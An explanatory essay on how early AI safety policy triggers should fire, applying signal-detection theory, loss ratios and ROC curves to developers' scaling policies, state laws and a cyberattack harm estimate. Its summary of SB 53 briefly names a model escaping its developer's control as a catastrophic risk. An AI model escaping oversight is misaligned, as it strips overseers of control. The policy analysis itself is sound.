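# How early an AI policy trigger should fire, given the costs of missed hazards and false alarms

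## What a policy trigger is and how it can fail

An AI policy trigger is a rule, written in advance, that starts a specified response when a measured sign of danger reaches a set level. Developers of the most capable AI models use triggers to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and lawmakers have begun to build on these rules. Choosing the level is hard. If it is high, the response may begin after serious harm has become possible. If it is low, a developer may pay for safeguards and hold back a useful product over a danger that is absent or years away. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

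The standard example is biological weapons, which Holden Karnofsky discussed in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The worry is that a language model could stand in for an expert adviser and so put a weapon within reach of many people who now lack the expertise. Karnofsky imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep knowledge of the field. If the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, the developer must reliably keep determined users from getting such advice. It must also make it highly unlikely that terrorists could obtain the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because anyone who has them can remove its safeguards. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

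The hazard level is the level of capability at which serious harm becomes possible without new safeguards, which here is the ability to guide the novice. Developers usually call it a "capability threshold", and Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire". No one can observe directly whether a model has reached it, because the decisive experiment would have novices build and release real weapons. Evaluators therefore measure an indicator, such as a score on questions about laboratory work, an expert rating, or the success rate of volunteers who attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty with the model's help. The trigger level is the value of the indicator at which the response starts. The response is the set of safeguards, together with any pause the developer needs to build them.

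Some indicators track harm more closely than others. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect proxy, according to the *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. A direct estimate of risk would be a better guide, but AI lacks the long record of failures that allows aviation regulators to set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Most developers have compromised by using capability as the indicator.

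Trigger levels usually sit below the hazard level, partly because safeguards take time to build. Practical tests are also easier than the hazardous task itself, so a good score suggests that a model may be near the hazard level, not that it has reached it. Under its first policy, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of its use). It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the trigger and hazard levels, so that a model could not go from safe to dangerous between two tests. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise one.

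Some dangers don't need a trigger. As Karnofsky (2024) points out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a developer can adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible. Timing becomes a problem only when the response is expensive or slow.

### Where the commitments came from

Rules of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place" are called if-then commitments. The idea developed in 2023, when Karnofsky worked on it with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended that such a policy include limits on capability, protections, evaluations, a planned response and a way to hold the developer to its commitments. Part of the appeal was political, since people who expected catastrophe soon and people who thought the worry premature could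 accept the same rule. Development would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared and otherwise continue.

That bargain depends on accurate evaluations, as METR acknowledged. It was not sure that anyone could build metrics that reliably catch early warning signs without "constantly sounding false alarms". The two camps could also agree on the form of the rule but disagree about where to set the threshold, which can revive their old dispute over how soon the danger would come.

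Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind (2024) published its own the next May. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most describe dangerous levels of capability and compare them with evaluation results.

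GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. Developers therefore still largely choose how high to set a trigger, though outsiders can see more of that choice. Federal law may go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block releases, in a draft that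 would also override state AI laws.

### Four outcomes

At any moment, the hazard is either present or absent, and the trigger either fires or does not. This gives four possible outcomes, shown here for the novice-weapons case.

| | The model can guide a novice | The model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger fires** | Hit: safeguards go up against a real danger | False alarm: the developer bears costs and delay, and users lose some legitimate help, for no gain in safety |
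| **The trigger stays silent** | Miss: the model goes out with safeguards too weak for what it can do | Correct silence: the model goes out, and nobody pays for safeguards it does not need |

A trigger can miss a hazard because testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, and a user with better prompts or extra tools later succeeds. A false alarm can happen because the model has memorised answers to questions like those in the test but could not guide anyone through a real project. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, writing that they may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative.

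The columns sort models by what they can do, whether or not anyone attempts an attack. This matters because if a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, outsiders can't tell a hit from a false alarm. The safeguards may have prevented the attack that would have justified them. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That evidence alone is not enough to determine which column those models belong in. Even the hardest test would leave some doubt, since a model may pass in a controlled setting and still add little to the danger in the world. In that situation, Karnofsky advises assuming a strong possibility that the capability is there and acting on it.

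### Late alarms and early alarms

The table leaves out timing, which matters because AI capability changes. Lead time runs from the alarm until the hazard arrives, and response time runs from the alarm until the safeguards work. If the response time is longer, a correct alarm can still come too late. For example, if safeguards take nine months to build and a model reaches the hazard level five months after the alarm, the public spends the next four months no better protected than if the trigger had missed the danger, unless the developer holds the model back.

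An if-then commitment therefore depends heavily on the promise to hold a model back, because that promise makes the developer wait instead of leaving the public exposed. The promise has weakened. Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer commits the company to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what competitors do, because, the company argues, pausing alone could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company now commits to delaying its most capable models only in stated circumstances, for instance when it has a clear lead, though it says it would strongly consider a pause in others. Once a developer has published a model's weights, delay no longer helps, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

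An alarm can also come early and be easily mistaken for a false one. Suppose a trigger fires in March, but closer testing shows that the model cannot guide a novice, so a critic records a false alarm. In December, the developer's next model can guide a novice. If the safeguards took eight months to build, the March alarm left one month to spare, and an alarm in June would have come too late.

Each new model has tended to be more capable than the last, so many apparent false alarms are probably of this kind. Some developers fire triggers early on purpose. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes "alert thresholds", which flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared a threshold for AI-accelerated research met because of what it expected from future models,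 not what it had observed in current ones.

Still, some alarms really are false. Karnofsky allows that tight controls on materials and on DNA synthesis might make weapons infeasible to produce even with expert advice. If so, a model that gives excellent advice would never create the hazard, and safeguards against it would have no benefit. An alarm that is merely early puts useful protection in place too soon, and wastes only the resources and effort spent on having it before it is needed. Better knowledge of the threat helps prevent false alarms, while early ones call for better forecasts of when the capability will arrive, or a less burdensome first step.

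Anyone judging a trigger by its record has to separate early alarms from false ones before counting them. Counting early alarms as false makes the false-alarm rate look worse than it is, which creates pressure to raise the trigger level and so makes late alarms more likely. But a trigger's defenders can also abuse the distinction by calling every false alarm early, a claim that no amount of waiting can refute.

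The rule's writers can distinguish early alarms from false ones by setting a period in advance, such as the time needed to build the safeguards plus the interval until the next test. If the hazard arrives within that period, the alarm was early and counts as a success. Otherwise it was false, even if the hazard appears years later. The choice of period is a judgement, and a long one makes the trigger look better, but nobody can extend it once the results are known.

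### Separating the evidence from the line

Signal-detection theory is the standard tool for decisions of this kind. It grew out of radar work in the 1940s and early 1950s, when engineers needed to know how faint an echo an operator should report as an aircraft, since random noise makes similar marks on the screen. Psychologists, including Wilson Tanner and John Swets, soon applied it to human perception. A listener who reports nearly every faint tone may have sharp hearing, or may just be quick to say "yes". To tell which, researchers need to count both the tones the listener detects and the times the listener says "yes" when there was no tone.

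The theory thus separates the quality of the evidence from where the observer draws the line, which here is the trigger level. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures the quality of the evidence as the number of standard deviations between the average reading with the hazard and the average reading without it.

This example illustrates the difference with invented numbers, not estimates for real AI models. Of 1,000 models, 100 are hazardous, a base rate of 10%. Test scores for the hazardous and harmless models follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 1.5 standard deviations apart.

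| Discriminability (d′) | Trigger level | Misses among 100 hazardous models | False alarms among 900 harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Midway between the two averages | 23 | 204 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 standard deviations lower | 7 | 450 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 standard deviations higher | 50 | 60 |
| 3.0 | Midway between the two averages | 7 | 60 |

With the weaker test, moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering it cuts the misses from 23 to 7 and more than doubles the false alarms. The better test, in the last row, has as few misses as the low line and as few false alarms as the high one. An argument about a trigger can therefore be about the test or the line, and people who complain of too many false alarms do not always notice which they want to change.

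If a developer cannot improve the test in time, it can still choose the level at which the trigger fires. The best level depends on how likely the hazard is and how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm, and a short formula gives that level when both are known. If capability is rising, the developer must also decide how far ahead of the hazard the alarm should come. After the trigger fires, the developer must decide whether to act at once or test again first, since a second test may be far less burdensome than the full response.

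## The best trigger level when costs and odds are known

Suppose a developer knows how common the hazard is, what a missed hazard and a false alarm each cost, and how test scores vary among hazardous and harmless models. No developer of a real AI model knows all of this, but the ideal case is worth solving because it has an exact answer and shows how these factors together determine the best trigger level.

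The best trigger level is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss per model if the developer used the same rule on a very large number of models. Let p be the base rate, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Then:

expected loss = p × M × (1 − hit rate) + (1 − p) × F × (false-alarm rate)

The first half covers hazardous models that don't set off the trigger, and the second half covers harmless ones that do. Both costs are measured relative to the correct decision, so correct decisions add nothing to the total. M is therefore the harm from a miss minus the price of the safeguards that would have prevented it.

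The invented example has a 10% base rate and a d′ of 1.5, so scores average 0 for harmless models and 1.5 for hazardous ones, in standard deviations. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of 20, giving a loss ratio of 20. A trigger that never fires has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, and one that always fires has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A test is therefore useful only if it brings the expected loss below 0.9.

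### Deriving the rule

Imagine starting with a trigger level so high that no model reaches it, and lowering it in small steps. Each step brings a thin slice of scores above the line. For every hazardous model in the slice the developer saves M, and for every harmless one it pays F. High on the scale the slices contain relatively many hazardous models, so lowering the line saves more than it costs. Further down, harmless models crowd the slices and the balance tips. The developer should stop at the score where the saving equals the cost:

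p × M × (height of the hazardous curve) = (1 − p) × F × (height of the harmless curve)

The ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a score is if the hazard is present than if it is absent. Rearranging the equation gives the rule. The trigger should fire when:

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [F / M]

The first bracket is the odds against the hazard before the test, and the second is one divided by the loss ratio. In the example, the threshold is 9 × 1/20, or 0.45. A likelihood ratio below 1 means the score is more typical of a harmless model than a hazardous one, so the best trigger here fires even on some scores that are mild evidence of safety.

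The same condition appears in research on perception. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* derived it by setting the slope of expected reward to zero, as a benchmark for animals that sorted stimuli into two categories. On a graph, the best threshold is where the two categories' curves cross, after each curve is scaled by how often its category appears and how often a correct response earns a reward.

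For bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a score x is e raised to the power d′x − d′²/2. Setting this equal to the threshold, k, and solving for x gives the trigger level:

x* = ln(k) / d′ + d′ / 2

The second term is the midpoint between the two averages, and the first moves the trigger level away from it. When k is 1, the logarithm is zero and the trigger level stays at the midpoint. In the example, ln(0.45) is −0.80, which divided by 1.5 gives −0.53. Adding 0.75 puts the trigger level at 0.22, much nearer the harmless average than the hazardous one. This formula fails if the curves have different widths. Very low scores can then also indicate the hazard, so the trigger should be based on the likelihood ratio instead of the raw score.

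### The same rule as a probability

A test result changes the odds of the hazard by simple multiplication: the odds after the test equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Putting this into the rule gives an equivalent version, which is often easier to use. The trigger should fire when:

probability of the hazard > F / (F + M)

The best trigger level is a hazard probability of 1/(1 + loss ratio). With a loss ratio of 20, this is 1/21, so the developer should act once the probability of the hazard passes 4.8%.

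The formula has no separate term for the base rate because the updated probability already includes it, but the base rate still affects the score at which the trigger should fire. If one model in 100 were hazardous, instead of one in ten, the developer should still act at an updated probability of 4.8%, but the trigger level would rise from 0.22 to 1.82 and the trigger would catch only 38% of hazardous models. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that how sure a scientist must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, reply that the seriousness of mistakes can't determine a threshold without the base rate, which philosophers had largely overlooked in their long debate on the question.

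Physicians already use thresholds of this size. The National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* describes patients with a suspected clot in the lung who are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would start anticoagulants for these patients even if the probability of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%. By the formula, this implies that they regard a miss as 9 to 19 times as bad as needless treatment. Kaivanto and Steel call this inference "reverse engineering", and it works on any threshold, even if the person who set it never thought about costs. For example, a developer that waits until the hazard is more likely than not acts as though a miss were no worse than a false alarm.

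The formula does not always favour early action. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donated kidneys, where a model estimates whether a kidney should stay in the normal sequence of offers. In the main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence costs half as much as wrongly keeping it in, so a kidney stays only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

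Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the rule to work out how much evidence of safety a developer needs before it releases a model. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay needs a clean test result that is 100 times less probable for an unsafe model than for a safe one. If an unsafe model produces harmful output on one prompt in 100, and a safe model does so half as often, that takes 915 prompts with no harmful output. If the unsafe rate is one in 10,000, and the safe rate is again half that, it takes 92,097. The running example requires much weaker evidence. The clean result need only be 0.45 times as probable for an unsafe model as for a safe one, instead of 0.01 times, so 159 clean prompts would be enough at the one-in-100 rate.

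### The ROC curve and the tangent line

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every trigger level, so it shows every choice the test allows. A useless test gives a straight diagonal, because the trigger fires as often on harmless models as on hazardous ones. The better the test, the more the curve bulges towards the top left corner, where the trigger catches every hazard with no false alarms. These are points on the curve for the running example.

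| Trigger level | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Slope of the curve | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0% | 0% | – | 2.00 |
| 1.50 | 7% | 50% | 3.08 | 1.06 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 77% | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| **0.22** | **41%** | **90%** | **0.45** | **0.57** |
| 0.00 | 50% | 93% | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| −0.75 | 77% | 99% | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Always fires | 100% | 100% | – | 0.90 |

The slope at any point on the curve equals the likelihood ratio of the score at that point. Now draw a straight line through all the combinations of hit rate and false-alarm rate that have the same expected loss. Its slope is 0.45, because the developer breaks even when it gains 0.45 percentage points of hits for each extra point of false alarms. There is one such line for every level of loss, all of them parallel, and the lines nearer the top left have lower losses. The best line the developer can reach just touches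 the curve, and at that point the curve has the same slope as the line. Here the tangent line is:

hit rate = 0.71 + 0.45 × false-alarm rate

It touches the curve at a false-alarm rate of 41% and a hit rate of 90%, the row in bold.

The expected loss changes slowly near the best trigger level, so small errors in setting the level matter little. Setting it one standard deviation too high adds 0.31 to the expected loss, about twice the 0.15 added by setting it one standard deviation too low.

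### Why most alarms can be false

Out of 1,000 models, the best trigger fires on 90 of the 100 hazardous ones and 372 of the 900 harmless ones. About four in five of these 462 alarms are false, even though the trigger is set at the best level. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer set the trigger too low.

Most alarms in the example are false because harmless models outnumber hazardous ones by nine to one, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. But the 372 false alarms add only 372 units of loss, while the 90 hits prevent 1,800. Suppose the developer raised the trigger level until only 5% of harmless models set it off, the false-alarm rate that scientists conventionally accept. A much larger share of the alarms, about half, would then be true, but the trigger would miss 56 of the 100 hazardous models. The expected loss would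 rise to 1.16, which is twice the minimum and worse than acting on every model without any test.

Biologists use the same reasoning to explain why healthy bodies produce so much needless anxiety, pain and coughing. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) imagines an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion and must decide whether to flee. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack means a loss equal to 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse gets this threshold by dividing 100 by 10,000. The formula above gives the same threshold when losses are net. An animal that flees a real lion still uses 100 calories, so the net loss from staying is 9,900, the loss ratio is 99 and the threshold is 1/100.

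A response has a 99% chance of being a false alarm only when the noise is right at the threshold, though Nesse applies that figure to all responses. The animal also runs from louder noises, which may mean a 30% chance of a lion, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. Similarly, in the running example, an alarm that only just reaches the trigger level has a 95% chance of being false, but about 80% of all alarms are false.

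In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) use illustrative numbers to describe the trade-off in breast-cancer screening. Lowering the threshold from a 5% probability of cancer to 2% finds 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80. It also raises false alarms, which bring distress and further tests, from 20 to 50 in every 100 women without cancer. The better threshold depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. By the formula, 5% suits someone who thinks it is 19 times as bad, and 2% suits someone who thinks it is 49 times as bad.

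A high share of false alarms doesn't prove that a trigger is well placed, either. In the running example, a trigger that fired on every model would be wrong 90% of the time, so a false-alarm share near 90% over a long record would suggest that the test was adding no information.

### Precaution and innovation

The two ends of the ROC curve, where a trigger always or never fires, resemble two positions in the political argument over AI. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes policymakers as choosing an initial default somewhere between a red light and a green light. Supporters of the red light usually appeal to the precautionary principle. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.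 *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle now also covers public health and dangerous technologies, and that it could apply to AI because scientists disagree over whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

Opponents of precaution appeal to an innovation principle. European industry groups have promoted one since 2013, calling on the European Union to assess fully how any proposed rule would affect innovation. In the United States, the technology think tank ITIF (2019) set the innovation principle against the precautionary one and warned that policies aimed at hypothetical worst cases would slow the adoption of AI. Others complain that precaution can paralyse decisions. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* reports this criticism and explores ways to ease the tension between precaution and innovation.

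Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the two principles conflict only in their strong forms. The strongest version of precaution would forbid an activity until science shows that it will not cause damage. ITIF's version of the innovation principle is nearly the opposite, since it would not let "speculative concerns" hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto thinks both express protected values, which people refuse to trade for any amount of something else. In the formula, a protected value amounts to an infinite cost. If a miss is infinitely bad, the equal-loss lines are flat and the best point is the top right corner of the graph, where the trigger fires whatever the evidence. If a false alarm is infinitely bad, the lines are vertical and the best point is the bottom left corner, where the trigger never fires.

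The weak forms of these principles have no such effect. On Kaivanto's reading, weak precaution requires a full account of the cost of permitting something harmful (M), and the weak innovation principle requires a full account of the cost of blocking something harmless (F). Anyone who sets a trigger needs to know both costs.

With finite costs and overlapping bell curves, the best point never quite reaches a corner, so Kaivanto adds a tolerance. If the best point is close enough to the top right corner, almost any test result would lead to the same decision, and the regulator should give the red light without waiting for more science. If it is close enough to the bottom left corner, the regulator should give the green light. The range between them is amber, which Kaivanto calls "wait-and-monitor". A credible risk of serious damage does not automatically lead to a red light, because the best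 point may still fall in the amber range.

The width of the amber range depends on d′. In the illustrations, Kaivanto treats any point within 0.004 of the corner as being in it, on a graph whose sides have length 1. Applying that tolerance to the running example, with its 10% base rate, gives these limits.

| Discriminability (d′) | Green light if the loss ratio is below | Red light if the loss ratio is above |
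|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | about 2 | about 39 |
| 1.5 | about 0.05 | about 1,500 |

With a d′ of 1.5, a miss has to be about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm before the test result stops affecting the decision. The example's loss ratio of 20 is far from both this upper limit and the lower one. With a much weaker test, the upper limit falls to 39. With a useless test, the amber range disappears and the decision switches directly from green to red at a loss ratio of 9.

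Kaivanto uses this last case to explain why the debate polarises. People who do not trust scientists to distinguish harmful AI from harmless AI will reason as though d′ were zero. Those who worry more about harm will then want to shut AI development down, and those who worry more about lost benefits will want no restrictions, even if neither side holds any value sacred. This explanation is plausible, but Kaivanto derives it from the model and offers no data on what either side believes. If it is right, better tests could narrow the dispute only when both sides trust the people running them.

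Kaivanto also argues that the precautionary principle makes up for a mismatch between how scientists and policymakers treat errors. By convention, scientists hold the false-alarm rate at 5% whatever is at stake, while policymakers have to weigh false alarms against missed hazards. In Kaivanto's view, no one would need the principle if scientists reported probabilities and policymakers combined them with stated losses.

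### Sandboxes and the missing price of waiting

Kaivanto's practical example of the amber range is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a firm test a product under supervision, on a small scale and for a limited time, often six months. Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea in 2016, and the country's medicines regulator opened a sandbox for AI medical devices, called AI Airlock, in 2024. The limits on scale and time keep the cost of a wrong decision small, so the best point stays in the amber range. During the test, the regulator gets better estimates of M and F and learns to distinguish good products from bad ones, which raises d′. The firm can also change its product to avoid a red light.

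When the trial ends, so do the limits on scale, and the costs return to their original levels unless the firm has changed the product. The lasting benefit is therefore mostly better knowledge. If the regulator learned little from the sandbox, the trial would only have postponed the same decision.

Kaivanto argues that this approach fails for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A regulator can list what might go wrong with software that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses, and careless or malicious users will find others its developer never intended. Such models also spread easily across borders, and some run on the user's own computer. No one can list all the possible errors, so no one can work out M and F, which the theory needs to justify a sandbox.

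If that argument is sound, it could undermine any trigger level, not just those for sandboxes, because every trigger level depends on the same two costs. But it applies mainly to a single verdict on a model as a whole. Kaivanto also insists that the costs depend on the particular response, so an analyst has to choose the response before calculating anything. AI developers' triggers already work in roughly this way. A trigger for help with biological weapons concerns one hazard and a specific set of safeguards, and an analyst can at least try to put bounds on M and F for that pair. The objection still fully applies to dangers that no one has thought of, which have no trigger.

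The regulator in this model has only one decision date, when it either acts or does not, so "wait-and-monitor" does not involve waiting for more evidence, despite its name. When the best point lies in the amber range, the test result determines whether the regulator acts. In the running example, the developer adds safeguards to 462 of the 1,000 models and releases the other 538 without them, holding none back for further study.

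"Let the test decide" is a more accurate name, and medicine has used that idea for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set out two thresholds for the probability of disease. Physicians should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and run the test and follow its result in between. With the running example's costs and Kaivanto's tolerance, the test affects the decision for any base rate between about 0.03% and 89%.

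Kaivanto recognises that the model has only one date and, as a partial remedy, suggests adding the value of better future evidence to the cost of a miss, because a regulator who wrongly permits a harmful product loses the chance to decide later with a better test. This lowers the trigger level. It does not show how long to wait, what harm might happen in the meantime, or what the delay would cost. Answering those questions requires a model with at least two dates.

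Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups will dispute nearly every number in the calculation. Disagreement about costs alone can greatly change the best trigger level. With the same test and 10% base rate, the best trigger for a loss ratio of 5 fires on 13% of harmless models and catches 64% of hazardous ones, while the best trigger for a loss ratio of 100 fires on 80% and catches 99%.

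## What a miss and a false alarm cost

To replace the running example's invented loss ratio of 20 with a real figure, an analyst picks one hazard and one response, then compares what would happen with and without the response.

A miss adds only the harm that a timely response would have prevented. If a dangerous model would cause 1,000 units of harm and safeguards would stop 420 of them, the other 580 would happen either way and don't affect whether to add the safeguards. Similarly, if attackers could switch to an equally capable model from another company, safeguards on the first model would prevent little harm, however terrible the attack. Companies can abuse this argument, because each can use its rivals' expected recklessness to excuse its own.

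A false alarm makes the developer spend money on engineering and compliance and lose revenue while it waits. The developer may also turn away legitimate users, who lose the benefits of the product. Responding to a false alarm can also create new risks. A pause in development removes the danger of training a stronger model, but Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the current model stays in use, and each extra month gives it more chances to do harm. Holding back a model that is good at hacking also keeps it from defenders who would use it to find and repair weaknesses.

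If a response costs the same whether or not the hazard is present, the rule for when to act becomes very simple. The developer should respond when:

probability of the hazard > cost of the response / harm it would prevent

This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, F / (F + M), because F + M is the total harm prevented. The next table applies it to three responses to the same hazard. The numbers are again invented, with a 10% base rate and a d′ of 1.5. Each row shows what that response adds to the ones above it.

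| Response | Added cost | Added harm prevented | Loss ratio | Act above a probability of | Trigger level | Harmless models that set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 2 | 200 | 99 | 1% | −0.85 | 80% |
| Stronger safeguards | 20 | 420 | 20 | 4.8% | 0.22 | 41% |
| Halt to training | 75 | 300 | 3 | 25% | 1.48 | 7% |

Every row has the same evidence and hazard, but monitoring should start on weak evidence and training should halt only on strong evidence. A policy that uses one alarm for all three responses will start monitoring too late, halt training too early, or both.

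### From a limit on risk to a trigger

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers start with a risk threshold, which states how much harm, at what probability, is too much. For example, a threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The developer then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to the harm, and uses it to look for the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the threshold. That is the hazard level, and the developer can set its trigger below it.

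Measuring different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars, lets a developer see whether its trigger for cyberattacks allows far more risk than its trigger for biological weapons. It also makes the developer consider how likely each harm is. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood exaggerates the cost of a miss and can make a trigger too strict.

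Whoever chooses the limit has to account for the losses from false alarms. That means weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the expense of reducing risk should count, and deciding which kind of error to prefer when the estimates are uncertain. Few regulators in any industry have worked through these choices systematically, and most seem to have copied limits from elsewhere. Shipping regulators are an exception. They took a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and measured the benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue would leave out much of what is lost to a false alarm, such as scientific advances that earn the developer little.

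Koessler and colleagues think current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for setting a trigger. They would use the estimates alongside expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design, and rely more on the estimates as they improve.

### The harms that the laws name

Legislators have already chosen a size of harm that developers must plan for. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

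- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) brought the same definition into New York's RAISE Act. The earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

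These definitions give the size of a harm but not the probability at which a developer should act. Their only guide to likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material," which neither definition quantifies. That missing number can matter more than the size of the harm. Suppose a dangerous model is certain to lead to a $1 billion incident unless the developer spends $48 million on safeguards that would prevent it. The loss ratio is then about 20. If a dangerous model would lead to such an incident only one time in ten, the expected harm falls to $100 million and the loss ratio to about 1.1.

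### An estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, have tried to calculate the harm side of the ratio. For each type of attack, they use this equation:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

To calculate the harm that AI adds, take the harm from each type of attack with AI, subtract the harm without AI, and add up the differences.

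The baseline estimate is that cybercrime without AI's help costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It draws on surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and on global spending on security. The estimate is far above the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, because most losses go unreported and the FBI figure leaves out most of the world.

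Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a success rate of 50% and a loss of $4 million per success, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that criminals with access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would make 5,000 more attempts with a success rate of 60%, adding $12 billion in harm. Across all ten types, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through the developer's servers. The total differs for other forms of access.

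| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range if the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
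| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The difference between two rows is the harm that a restriction would prevent. To get M, a developer subtracts the cost of the restriction from that figure. On these numbers, adding filters to a public model would prevent $28.6 billion of harm a year, and limiting it to vetted customers would prevent $67.6 billion.

These estimates are less exact than they look, because Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes, the success rates and the effect of each restriction themselves to illustrate the method. The estimates also leave out any help AI gives defenders. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, where Anterola and colleagues expect defensive AI to help most. Even if defenders offset that entire share, about $18 billion would remain.

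The paper's only firm claim is that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm a year, which holds across the baseline's whole interval. The $1 billion threshold comes from SB 53 and serves as a rough yardstick. The law applies it to a single incident, whereas the paper's total consists mostly of small crimes that would never meet the legal definition.

The proposed trigger is much simpler than the calculation. A developer would strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero. The developer would fix the number of runs and the computing budget in advance. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. In tests of models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six.

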